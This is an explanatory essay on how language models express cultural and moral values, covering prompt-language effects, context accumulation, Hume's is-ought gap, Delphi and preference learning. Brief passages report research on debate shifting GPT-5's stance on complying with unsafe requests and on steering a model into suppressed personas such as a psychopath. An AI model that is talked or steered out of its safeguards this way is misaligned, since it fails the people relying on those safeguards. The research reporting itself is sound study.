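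Models also imitate some groups better than others. In the 90-society study, errors were smaller for more developed societies, with correlations between −.52 and −.77. Most of this link, and in some cases all of it, disappeared after Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for two other properties associated with smaller errors. More developed societies tended to have norms closer to the international average, and their ratings differed more from one scenario to another. Even if rich countries supply more of the training text, that may not be the main reason for the link.

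A model can also voice a stereotype of a group instead of the group's actual norms. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, on behalf of users from ten countries. Two other language models scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and he compared the scores with answers to the World Values Survey. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. For Japan, it was 0.43 points more collectivist, which he attributes to an outdated stereotype of Japanese society in the training text.

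The Japanese result depends heavily on the benchmark, which uses questions about topics such as divorce, religion and obedience. Japan scores 4.07 on it, well above the United States at 3.52. A different choice of questions might make the same advice look accurate. The two scoring models' ratings also correlated only moderately (.575).

### The language of the prompt

The advice experiment also separated the effect of a question's language from that of the user's stated country. Prompts were in English or the main language of the user's country, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India." When the country was stated, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist on a five-point scale and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist, while GPT-5.4's advice did not change significantly. Both shifts are small, and it is unclear whether either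 would remain significant after correcting for having tested three models. Adding the country's name to an English prompt had a larger effect, making the advice 0.55 to 1.21 standard deviations more collectivist, depending on the model.

Other work also finds that naming a culture does more to bring a model's answers in line with that culture than writing in its language. In *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), Bulté and Rigouts Terryn gave ten models 63 survey questions in 11 languages, with and without an instruction to answer from a particular culture's perspective. The instruction brought answers closer to those of people in the country than the language did, and using both worked no better than giving the instruction in English. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025), Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues call the difference in performance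 with and without an explicit cultural context the "explicit-implicit localization gap". When asked a question in the local language, a model may give an answer centred on the English-speaking world even if it has information about local norms.

The language of a prompt can still change a model's answers a great deal. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) tested how much money models would accept on a user's behalf in return for an inconvenience. Of the changes it tried, switching the prompt from English to another language had by far the most prominent effect, and differences in the cost of living did not clearly explain the pattern. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found only sparse and inconsistent relationships between models' moral judgements in several languages and the values of people who speak them. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026),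 switching between English and Chinese changed GPT's and DeepSeek's scores on two cultural dimensions each, but most of the other comparisons showed no significant difference.

To check whether the changes went in the right direction, Eriksson and colleagues repeated their test for 16 societies in the languages of the original survey. The correlations with people's ratings rose by .04 to .12, and the models recovered between 22% and 69% of the missing variation. But when they asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages, the extra variation matched real differences better in only two of the four models. Changing the language also cannot distinguish groups that speak the same one. Algerians and Saudis gave different ratings on the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the difference in either Arabic or English.

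### Earlier turns

A conversation or a long document can change the views a model states even when nobody asks it to adopt a new perspective. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked six models to support or oppose positions on 51 political questions, such as gun control. The models then read up to 80,000 words by or about conservative or progressive figures and answered again. Grok 4's answers shifted in 27.2% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4's in 18.4% and GPT-5's in 13.5%. When GPT-5 researched a topic on the web instead, its answers shifted in only 1.7% of cases, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the larger shift after reading.

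Conversations designed to persuade had larger effects. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5's stated position had shifted in 54.7% of cases. That figure covers both moral dilemmas and questions about whether to comply with unsafe requests, so it doesn't measure only changes in moral views.

These results have two possible explanations. *The Conservative Mind*, one of the books in the reading test, contains arguments, and a model might respond to them much as a reader does. Its 80,000 words are also evidence that the current text comes from conservatives, so a text predictor should assign conservative opinions a higher probability, however weak the arguments are. Researchers can isolate the second effect with examples that contain verdicts but no arguments.

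### Examples as evidence about the speaker

Suppose the context contains several questions about family loans, each answered as a forum B regular would answer it. Each answer multiplies the odds that the speaker is from forum B, as did the greeting that was six times as common there. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each example adds a fixed amount to the log odds.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turn this into a formula for a model's behaviour. "In-context learning" is the usual name for a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its context, without any change to its parameters. The formula is:

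log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

Here b is the log odds of the target persona before any examples, N is the number of examples, and γ sets how much evidence they supply. Earlier experiments showed that later examples add less, so α is between 0 and 1; if it were zero, each example would count equally. The last term is the effect of steering. Steering towards the persona with strength m adds a·m to the log odds regardless of the text, as if the model had started with a different prior. The probability of an answer that fits the persona is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log odds)).

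For example, let b = −6, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5, and suppose a steering push adds 3 to the log odds.

| Examples from forum B | Chance of forum B's verdict | The same with the push |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 4 | 5% | 50% |
| 16 | 50% | 95% |
| 36 | 95% | 99.8% |

The first four examples barely change the output, although they supply as much evidence as the next twelve. The switch looks sudden because equal steps in log odds change the probability a lot near 50% and very little near 0% or 100%. For the same reason, the push raises the probability by 45 percentage points after 4 or 16 examples but by only about 5 after none or 36. The formula also gives the crossover, the number of examples at which the two verdicts are equally likely: N* = (−(b + a·m) ÷ γ)^(1 ÷ (1−α)). In the example, the push lowers the crossover from 16 examples to 4.

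Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They used five personas that post-training normally suppresses, including a psychopath, a narcissist and a moral nihilist. The context contained up to 128 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", each with the answer the persona would give. They fitted the four constants to the model's average behaviour, then predicted its answers at steering strengths left out of the fit. The predicted probabilities correlated with the observed ones at .98, and the predicted crossover points did so at .97.

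This is good evidence that behaviour follows the curve, at least for small models choosing between two answers. It is weaker evidence that the model infers who is speaking, because the formula also fitted a task with no persona to identify. In that task, the examples mislabelled the sentiment of financial sentences, and the model had to learn the new labelling rule. The personas were also personality types, not communities with their own norms. A forum's norms might follow the same curve, but the norms of several forums would compete at once, and the formula covers only a target and its opposite.

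### Cues that should not matter

Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) argued in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* that a model can express many perspectives and that any prompt selects one of them, whether the user intends it or not. At the time, many researchers were giving language models psychological questionnaires and reporting the results as the models' values. Kovač and colleagues objected that this treats a model as one individual.

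Researchers gave a ChatGPT model from March 2023 standard questionnaires on ten personal values and six cultural ones, and varied context that should have been irrelevant. In one experiment, each question followed a short conversation about chess, history, poetry, grammar or jokes. In another, it appeared in a chat, a configuration file, or code in Python, C++ or LaTeX. Both changes significantly affected the scores for all sixteen values. The model scored higher on indulgence after jokes than after grammar correction, and lower on benevolence in C++ than in chat. Opening paragraphs from Wikipedia articles on musical genres affected the scores for thirteen of the sixteen values. None of these texts contains an argument for a value, so persuasion can't explain the changes.

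Some of these shifts could be sensible predictions. People who have just been telling jokes may well be in an indulgent mood. The link between C++ and a less benevolent speaker is less obvious, though a model may have learned that text in code files rarely expresses concern for others.

Kovač and colleagues also measured how much models change their values when instructed to. They told 16 models to answer as someone who cared greatly about certain values, then subtracted the average score for the other values from the average for the chosen ones. A result of 0 means the instruction made no difference. GPT-3.5 responded strongly to instructions about personal values, scoring .68, although irrelevant changes of context also affected it. No model exceeded .28 for cultural values, and several older models stayed near 0 on everything.

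Later work found that the culture newer models appear to reflect still depends on irrelevant changes in question format. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data.

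The same instability appeared when the models made choices instead of answering questions about values. Khan and colleagues had them judge job applicants' cover letters, rewritten to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist. When the researchers asked for reasons before the rating, the models' preferences changed significantly on three of six cultural dimensions. The same happened when they told the model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

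### Are the measured values artefacts of the questionnaire?

Khan and colleagues conclude that many reported cultural values are products of the test. In their sharpest example, they revisit Mazeika and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. GPT-4o showed a similar kind of ranking when it had to choose between saving lives in two countries, but when they added a "no preference" option, it chose that option for every pair.

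This shows that the ranking depends on the format, but it doesn't show that the neutral answer is more genuine, because post-training may have taught GPT-4o to treat neutrality as the proper response to such a question. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) point out that survey-style questions often draw neutral or safety-minded answers, which can hide a preference. They turned survey questions into practical dilemmas and measured the probability the model gave each choice. In three open models, steering one cultural dimension also shifted another, matching correlations in human survey data, a pattern that purely random answers would not have shown.

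*Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence of structure. Psychologists have found that people's values form a rough circle, with compatible values such as creativity and novelty next to each other and conflicting ones such as creativity and conformity far apart. Rozen and colleagues gave six models a 57-item questionnaire on 19 values, 300 times under each type of prompt. They then compared the correlations between values in the models' answers with those in the answers of 53,472 people.

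With a plain prompt, the models' answers didn't match the human pattern. GPT-4 ranked obedience to rules first, though people rank it sixteenth, and care for people close to oneself eighteenth, though people rank it first. The researchers then added a "value anchor", an instruction to answer as a person who cares about one thing, such as "protecting the natural environment". With the anchor, the models gave high scores to that value and its neighbours and lower scores to distant values. A measure of distance from the human pattern ranged from 0.42 to 0.92 with the plain prompt and from 0.10 to 0.23 with the anchor.

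A sceptic can reply that the anchor supplies the value and that the model only has to know which other values go with it. The result therefore supports the claim that models can voice a coherent set of values, which is different from having one. The experiment also didn't include reversed answer options under each anchor, so its result doesn't directly address Khan and colleagues' objection.

The two sets of results may still be compatible. A plain questionnaire gives little information about who is answering, so several speakers remain plausible and a trivial cue can change which one the model voices. A value anchor makes one kind of speaker far more likely, so, by the log-odds formula, a trivial cue should then make little difference. Researchers could test this by measuring whether format effects shrink as the instruction becomes more specific.

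Khan and colleagues' own steering experiment counts against this reconciliation. They told the models to answer as people from each of 15 countries, and the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human responses as different countries' human responses were from one another. A prompt tuned on some of the human answers reduced the ratio to 1.94. Part of the gap is expected, because national averages lie closer together than individuals do, and a model that picks one option per question resembles an individual. But the large difference between the two prompts shows that the apparent success of switching depends heavily on wording. A country's name may also be a weak cue, since Nigerians disagree about many questions that a person devoted to obeying rules would answer predictably.

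### When no group is named

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) was an early measurement of the opinions that models express. It found that two OpenAI models that typically gave liberal opinions gave notably conservative ones on religious topics, which Khan and colleagues cite as a warning against summarising a model with a single label. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) compared five models' survey answers with the values of different countries and found the answers closest to the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. More recently, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that models from different developers gave similar answers, neutral on most topics but progressive on some, such as social tolerance. The default persona that post-training creates may explain some of this similarity.

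For a current measurement of everyday norms, Eriksson and colleagues asked the four models to rate all 150 scenarios with no society named, then compared each model's ratings with its own estimates for the 90 named societies. The United States was the closest match for three models and the second closest for the fourth. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were also near the top. The models' estimates for the United States were often far from the average of their estimates for the other societies, so the match was not due to their treating it as a typical society.

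But when the researchers compared the unprompted ratings with the survey responses, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th, depending on the model. The unprompted ratings therefore resemble the models' picture of American norms more closely than they resemble the norms that American respondents reported. A user in Ohio who asks whether it was rude to refuse his sister a loan may also get an answer that doesn't quite match his neighbours' norms.

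Even when a question doesn't name a group, its language can still act as a cue. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, models gave users who hadn't stated a country more collectivist advice in other languages than in English, by 0.32 to 0.75 standard deviations depending on the model. A model's default norms measured in English may therefore differ from those it voices in Hindi or Korean.

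## Does the is–ought gap keep a text predictor from having norms?

The is–ought gap is a thesis about logic, so it does not settle whether training can give a text predictor norms. Many philosophers hold that no statement of what ought to be done follows from statements of fact alone. Pretraining exposes a network to facts about text, such as how often "selfish" follows the story of a refused loan on forum B, and none of these facts is an instruction to lend money to one's sister. Even if the philosophers are right, it does not follow that a text predictor could learn every norm ever written down and still have none.

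### From "is" to "ought"

In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the opening section of book III of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), Hume complained that moral philosophers reason for a while about God or human affairs using "is" and "is not", then suddenly use "ought" or "ought not" in every sentence. He thought that "ought" expresses a new relation, so a writer should explain how anyone could deduce it from such different sentences, a deduction that seemed to him "altogether inconceivable".

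Hume's law is the modern thesis that no set of purely factual premises entails a substantive ought. Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion could not be false while the premises are all true. "Forum B condemns brothers who refuse" does not entail "he ought to lend", since someone could accept the first and deny the second. Adding "people ought to do what forum B approves of" would make the argument valid, but that premise is an ought. The word "substantive" excludes empty conclusions such as "either he ought to lend or it is not the case that he ought to", which is true whatever the facts are.

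In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior gave a counterexample to the is–ought gap that relies mainly on the word "or". *Barriers to Entailment* (Pigden, 2025), a review of Gillian Russell's book of the same name, presents it as a dilemma about one sentence, D, lightly paraphrased here: "Either the English often drink tea or all New Zealanders ought to be shot."

- "The English often drink tea" entails D, because an "or" sentence is true whenever one of its halves is.
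- "The English do not often drink tea" and D together entail that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, because the first premise rules out one half of D and leaves the other.

If D is a moral claim, the first argument goes from a fact to a moral claim. If D isn't a moral claim, the second argument goes from two non-moral premises to a definite moral conclusion. Either way, Hume's law is false as people usually state it.

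Philosophers have responded by restating the law more carefully. In 1989 Pigden pointed out that the first argument's validity doesn't depend on the moral words in its conclusion. It would be just as valid if D ended "or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs". His version of the law allows a conclusion to contain moral words that are absent from the premises only if they can be replaced in this way. This requires him to treat "ought" as ordinary, non-logical vocabulary and deny that the logics of obligation are real logics. Gerhard Schurz avoided this in 1997 with a proof that treats "ought" as a logical word and shows that whatever comes under it can be replaced without affecting validity.

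Russell (2022), in *How to prove Hume’s Law*, derived a version of the law from a more general theorem, which her book develops. The loan example illustrates the idea. We start with a complete description of the facts and a list of ideal worlds, meaning possible worlds where everything happens as it ought to. "He ought to lend" is true if he lends in every world on the list. If we keep the facts fixed but replace the list with one containing only worlds where he keeps his money, "Forum B condemns refusing" is still true but "he ought to lend" is false. The first sentence therefore does not entail the second.

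Premises that stay true however the list changes generally cannot entail a conclusion that depends on the list. The only exception is a conclusion that, given the premises, also stays true however the list changes. Prior's first argument falls under this exception, because the popularity of tea makes D true whatever the ideal worlds are like. The premises of his second argument are not purely factual, because when tea-drinking is uncommon, D can be true only if the ideal worlds are bad for New Zealanders.

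Russell's theorem also covers other barriers to entailment, including those from particular claims to universal ones and from claims about the past to claims about the future. Pigden concludes that Hume's law does not support the view that moral claims are neither true nor false, since nobody thinks claims about the future lack a truth value just because the past does not entail them.

John Searle tried to cross the gap in a different way in 1964, by starting from a promise:

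1. Jones says, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars."
2. So Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. So Jones has placed himself under an obligation to pay.
4. So Jones is under an obligation to pay.
5. So Jones ought to pay.

Searle added factual conditions, such as that Jones was not acting in a play, and held that the step from promise to obligation is part of what "promise" means. The standard objection is that "obligation" is ambiguous here. A visitor who thinks promising is a silly custom can agree that Jones is obliged to pay by the local rules, just as she can agree that a chess player is obliged to move his king out of check. She need not agree that Jones ought to pay unless she also accepts that people ought to keep their promises. Russell (2023), in *Barriers to Entailment*, also replies to counterexamples that use speech acts such as promising, which are hard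 to express in formal logic.

Even if Searle was right, his method would derive few norms from forum B, because it requires someone to have made a promise, and the brother never promised his sister anything.

### Three gaps

Hume's law describes a logical gap between "forum B condemns refusing" and "refusing is wrong". It limits what a person can validly infer from facts about a forum, and so what those facts can justify. Two other gaps can also seem to show that a text predictor has no norms.

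The motivational gap is between judging that a refusal is wrong and being moved to lend. Hume used it in the same section to argue that the rules of morality are not conclusions of reason, because moral views produce and prevent actions but reason alone cannot. He also objected to philosophers who thought that any rational being who grasped the moral truths would obey them: "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it."

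Philosophers still disagree about how wide this gap is. Internalists think that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation, at least in someone who is rational. If a man says "I ought to lend" but feels no motivation to lend, they doubt that he means it. Externalists think that the motivation comes from something separate, such as a desire to do what is right, which most people happen to have. Their favourite example is the amoralist, who judges correctly that refusing is wrong but does not care. Internalists usually reply either that by "wrong" he means only "what other people call wrong", a use of moral words that Hare described, or that he is irrational in some way.

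Suppose a model labels every refusal "wrong" but, when a man asks it to answer his email, drafts a refusal to his sister. An externalist can say that the model judges correctly but isn't motivated by its judgement, while an internalist will say that it has made no moral judgement. They can agree about everything the model does, and both can accept that the norm did not guide the draft. So we can ask whether a norm guides a model without first deciding which of them is right.

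The training target also has a gap, because the loss measures how well the network predicts text, not whether a norm is correct or whether the network acts on it. If every regular on forum B were mistaken about family loans, a network that gave the correct verdict on B's threads would have a higher loss than one that repeated their mistake.

### The argument, step by step

The case against norms in a text predictor can be set out as follows:

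1. Pretraining supplies a network only with facts about text, namely which token came next in which context.
2. No set of purely factual premises entails a substantive ought.
3. So nothing in pretraining entails a norm.
4. A system can have a norm only if the material it learned from entails that norm.
5. So a network that has been through pretraining only has no norms.

The first premise holds even though a corpus contains many claims about what people ought to do, such as "You ought to lend her the money" in Forum B's threads. The loss measures how well the model predicts what somebody wrote, and it is a descriptive fact that somebody wrote this sentence. Taking every sentence in the corpus as true would not yield a usable set of norms either. The two forums contradict each other, and in classical logic a contradiction entails everything, including every possible ought-claim.

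Premise 2 is Hume's law, which holds with Russell's qualification. The argument fails at premise 4, which treats training as inference. A training algorithm adjusts the network's numbers so that it behaves slightly differently; it doesn't deduce conclusions from the corpus. Causes can have effects that they don't justify, as when coffee keeps people awake without giving them a reason to stay awake.

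Upbringing works this way too. Suppose a girl grows up in a family of forum B regulars. She hears her relatives complain about an uncle who kept his money, and they praise her when she shares. None of these events entails that she ought to lend to her brother. As an adult she lends to him anyway, and is ashamed the one time she does not. If premise 4 were true, she would have no norm about lending, and hardly anyone else would have norms either, because people acquire many of them before they can follow an argument. Hume would have rejected the premise, because he thought people distinguish virtue from vice by a feeling of approval or blame, not by deduction.

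Applied to the other barriers, Premise 4 would also rule out things that networks can do. Past temperatures do not entail tomorrow's temperature, but a network that has learned from them can forecast it. Likewise, the sentences in a corpus entail nothing about a sentence nobody has written yet, so a network that could acquire only what its training data entailed could not learn to predict new text.

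We can check a forecast against tomorrow's temperature and a text prediction against the next token, but nothing in the corpus lets us check in the same way whether refusing a sister is wrong. So the comparison with forecasting shows that a missing entailment need not prevent learning, but it gives no reason to trust a norm that a network has learned.

A defender of the argument could replace premise 4 with a weaker claim, such as that a system is justified in holding a norm only if its evidence supports that norm. The conclusion would then be that the corpus alone does not justify any norm in the network, which may well be true. But duellists held, and were guided by, norms that few people today would call justified.

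Pretraining gives a network dispositions as well as facts, because it determines what the network does with a given context. This complicates another argument against a text predictor having norms, which appeals to the motivational gap, the claim that knowing facts never moves anything to act. Whether these dispositions could motivate action as Hume thought the passions do depends on the finished network, and his law doesn't settle it. The upbringing example doesn't settle it either, because the girl wanted her relatives' approval before they taught her anything about loans, whereas a newly initialised network wants nothing.

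The strongest argument that a text predictor lacks norms is that its training loss doesn't reward following them. This is a reason for doubt, but not a proof. The loss doesn't reward knowing grammar as such either, yet networks learn grammar because it helps them predict text. We would need to examine models to find out whether prediction also produces behavior guided by norms.

### What the gap does rule out

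Even if a network acquires a norm from text, this does not show that the norm is right. The same procedure, applied to slaveholders' writings, could instil a norm that permits slavery. A developer who wants to defend a model's norm therefore has to give a reason other than its origin.

Hume's law also means that facts about conflicting groups do not settle which group to follow. Suppose again that 62% of all replies approve of the brother's refusal. A model could side with the majority, with the user's own forum, or with whichever forum has thought harder about families. "Follow the majority" and "advise people by the standards of their own community" are both claims about what the model ought to do. Another million threads would make the 62% estimate more precise, but would not show which rule to adopt. Someone has to choose a rule, and a developer who trains on everything and deploys the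 result has also chosen one, perhaps without noticing.

### Delphi

This problem became a public dispute in October 2021, when the Allen Institute for AI launched Delphi, an online system that gave moral verdicts on whatever visitors typed in. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe taking an 11-billion-parameter language model already trained on commonsense questions and training it further on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. Many of the situations came from Reddit, and the judgements came from crowd workers, who are paid small sums to do short tasks online.

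On situations it had not seen, Delphi matched the crowd workers' verdict 92.8% of the time. GPT-3, an OpenAI model, matched it 60.2% of the time when it received no examples. Delphi's answers could also change with small changes of context. It called killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. But it also called practising the drums fine at 12:15pm and rude at 12:30pm, and it called genocide "okay" if it created jobs.

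Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, objected to the whole Delphi project. Delphi learned to give a high probability to the judgement j that a worker had written about a situation s. Talat and colleagues argued that a model of p(j | s) can at best give the answers that a poll of the same workers would give. That could make it a tool for descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe about right and wrong. But Delphi's answers took the form "It's wrong", and they held that moral judgements are inherently prescriptive. They concluded that a machine that makes such judgements is a normative system, however its builders describe it.

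Talat and colleagues also objected to Jiang and colleagues presenting the variety of views in their data as a strength. It would be a strength in a survey, but a single moral code cannot contain conflicting verdicts. Averaging the views does not solve the problem. In 1907 Francis Galton reported that the average of many guesses at the weight of an ox came very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues think it is a category error to treat morality like the weight of an ox, which is a single value that anyone can check. They add that in parts of Europe a majority of people hold prejudices against Roma, and a model that averaged their judgements could inherit these prejudices.

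In a 2022 revision of their paper, Jiang and colleagues replied that reporting a moral belief does not mean endorsing it. They distinguished the descriptive claim "people think abandoning babies is bad" from the prescriptive claim "abandoning babies is bad", and said that Delphi's outputs were descriptive. They compared Delphi with the World Values Survey, which has published people's moral views by country since 1981 without telling anyone to adopt them. Claiming that people should follow Delphi's verdicts would require a further argument, which they said they neither made nor endorsed.

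This reply is right about the logic, but the World Values Survey is a poor comparison for the version of Delphi that was put online. The survey reports what share of a country's respondents gave each answer, while Delphi printed only the verdict, without mentioning respondents. That omission is the step from "forum B condemns refusing" to "refusing is wrong". A visitor who knew how Delphi worked could read "It's rude" as a detached statement about what American crowd workers would say, but many visitors had little reason to read it that way. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, the institute first billed Delphi as a "moral machine", added a disclaimer within days, and soon required visitors to accept terms and conditions before asking anything.

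However, a meat-eater can tell a vegetarian "you should not eat this dish" without prescribing anything himself, so Talat and colleagues go too far when they say that giving a moral judgement is normative whatever the context. Delphi's verdicts may still have strengthened the norms they repeated, but that claim needs evidence about their effect on readers.

Jiang and colleagues also argued that the conflicts in Delphi's data are no obstacle in principle, because moral philosophers often start from intuitions that contradict each other. The philosophers then revise their particular judgements and general principles in light of each other until they fit, a method called reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi does not resolve conflicts this way. They also suggest that a believer in objective moral truth could compare averaging to pooling guesses about the number of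 marbles in a jar, though they take no position on whether such truths exist. Pooling helps when people's errors point in different directions and cancel out, but a prejudice that most of them share remains in the average.

The team openly added norms of its own. It tested Delphi against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, then collected about 200,000 more answers from annotators, many on questions about gender, race and other identities, and retrained the system. Delphi's error rate on the human rights test fell from 1.30% to 0.68%. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the declaration excludes some opinions, such as those of people who support slavery. Using the declaration as the standard was a moral decision that did not follow from the crowd workers' judgements.

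Both sides later revised their papers. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) extended the objection to any system that generates moral judgements. They also noted the Delphi team's description of its data as a "moral textbook" for machines, and remarked that descriptive models "do not require textbooks, and do not make decisions".

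Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, are more careful to say whose judgements Delphi predicts. The abstract describes it as a system "trained to predict the moral judgements of US participants", and the text adds that most of the crowd workers were educated and white. The team released the judgements without necessarily endorsing them. But Jiang and colleagues still treat scores such as GPT-4's 79.5% match with the crowd workers' labels as a sign that such models have a limited moral sense. The score measures agreement with a particular set of Americans, so a model could lose points either by failing to predict their judgements or by answering from a different norm.

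Delphi only answered questions, so it clearly encoded and voiced norms but showed no sign of being guided by them. But in follow-up work that Jiang and colleagues mention, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2022) used it to steer software agents in text-based stories towards socially acceptable behaviour, so the agents' choices depended on predictions about crowd workers. The researchers supplied the missing ought by deciding that the agents should do what Delphi labelled acceptable.

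### Learning values from preferences

Most developers now rely on preferences rather than moral verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the assistant to score well with that second model. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that this approach inherits Hume's problem. The paper, which first appeared in 2025, claims that no fixed statement of human values can keep an increasingly capable system aligned. It gives three reasons:

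- Facts about behaviour do not determine what ought to be done.
- Human values conflict and may have no common measure, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued.
- AI systems change the world, and so change what words such as "consent" and "transparency" need to cover.

To illustrate the first reason, Spizzirri says someone might choose answer A over answer B because of a deep ethical commitment, a passing whim, conformity, a misunderstanding, or a wish to influence the AI. The recorded choice is the same in every case, and he says that no amount of further behavioural data could resolve the ambiguity.

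The example doesn't show this, because whether she chose on a whim or out of commitment is a factual question that more data can help answer. A researcher could ask her again next week, check whether she understood the answers, or see whether she sticks to her choice when it puts her at a disadvantage. The is–ought gap concerns a different question, which is whether the commitments are right. Even someone who knew exactly what every annotator was committed to, and why, could not deduce the answer from this alone.

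Spizzirri considers the objection that developers can simply assume a normative framework and use the data to fill in the details. In an assistance game, for example, an AI assumes that a person has a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, and tries to learn it by interacting with her. He replies that this moves the is–ought gap without closing it. In his view, assuming that human values take the form of a utility function is a normative commitment disguised as a modelling choice, and Berlin's critique shows that the assumption is false.

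The reply treats two assumptions as one. One is that a person's preferences fit a utility function, which is a factual claim about the person and may be false. The other is that the AI ought to serve those preferences, which is a normative commitment and can be stated openly. Under Hume's law, no one can do more than move the gap. With the premise "the assistant ought to do what this user would approve of on reflection", data about the user can support conclusions about what the assistant ought to do. The premise then needs a defence, as it would if a human adviser relied on it. Berlin's view, if correct, is a serious objection to putting all values into one ranking, but it is disputed and does not follow from the is–ought gap.

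Spizzirri gives similar answers to philosophers who believe in objective moral facts and to those who think that moral truths come from a rational procedure. He says people would still disagree about what the facts are or which procedure is right, and data on behaviour could not settle the disagreement. This is a fair objection to anyone who hopes to derive the answer from the data, but a weaker one to developers who are willing to argue for a moral position.

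Elsewhere the paper uses "is–ought gap" for a different problem. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and the developer then trains it on the revisions. Spizzirri says that the model learns which revisions count as compliant and not what the principles mean, and that the distance between the two "is the entire is-ought gap". But understanding a principle is separate from the principle being correct, since a model could understand a terrible principle perfectly. Whether the model grasps a principle or only matches a pattern depends on what training produced, so Spizzirri is describing the gap in the training target. No test could derive an ought from an is, but testing the model's behaviour on new cases can help to show whether it grasps the principle.

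His alternative is "open specification", in which a system keeps revising its values, and the concepts it uses to interpret them, through continuing contact with people. He says that neither this nor anything else can solve the is–ought gap, but he thinks openness would keep the gap from becoming a permanent error. If nothing can solve it, the gap affects open and fixed systems equally and is no reason to prefer open ones. The case for openness then depends on the other two parts of his argument, and on whether people would catch and correct a system's mistakes. An open system that kept learning from forum B would also revise its values, but nothing in Hume's law implies that the changes would be improvements.

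## Can training on prediction alone give a model norms of its own?

Training on prediction alone could give a model norms of its own as a by-product, but it does not reward the model for having them, and there is little evidence that base models do. This is hard to test because a base model has no default role, so there is no ordinary conversation in which researchers can observe its own choices.

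### What the loss rewards

Over a text of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, the pretraining loss is the average negative log probability of the actual next token:

L = −(1/T) × sum over t of ln P(x_t | all earlier tokens)

In the earlier example of a thread that gives no clue about its forum, 62% of replies approve of the refusal. If a network gives approval a probability of q, its expected loss is −0.62 ln q − 0.38 ln(1 − q), measured in nats because the logarithms are natural.

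| Probability given to approval | Expected loss in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.62 | 0.664 |
| 0.80 | 0.750 |
| 0.95 | 1.170 |

The average loss is lowest when the network assigns approval a probability q of exactly 0.62, the only point where the slope of the loss curve, −0.62/q + 0.38/(1 − q), is zero. A network that assigns 0.95 instead has a loss 0.43 nats lower on each approving reply but 2.03 nats higher on each condemning one, so its average loss is 0.506 nats higher. The minimum loss is 0.664 nats, and no predictor can go below it without more information about who is writing.

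The pretraining loss rewards matching the mix of views, but a different scoring rule could reward taking the majority's side. If the developer gave one point for each correct guess, a network that always guessed approval would score 62%, while a network that guessed approval 62% of the time would score only 0.62² + 0.38² = 53%.

Training on prediction limits which norms a network could have. If a network favored forum B's verdict in every context, it would predict forum A's threads badly, and training would weaken that preference. Such preferences could survive most easily where the corpus has too few examples to correct them. A norm that never affected the network's predictions would not affect the training loss, so training would neither create nor remove it.

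### When predictions become conduct

Once a program samples from the model's probabilities, the predictions have effects. Suppose a developer sets up a base model so that the most likely next text is the brother's reply to his sister, and a program sends her whatever the model writes. If the letters follow the same proportions as the verdicts, 62% will refuse the loan and 38% will promise it. The sampled letter then determines whether the sister gets the money, even though the network has only predicted text.

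In reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn from rewards, a policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. Repeated sampling from a text predictor is a policy in this sense. Its answers about family loans are like letters from a household where whoever is nearest the door answers the post. Each letter may express a firm view even though the household has no rule about lending.

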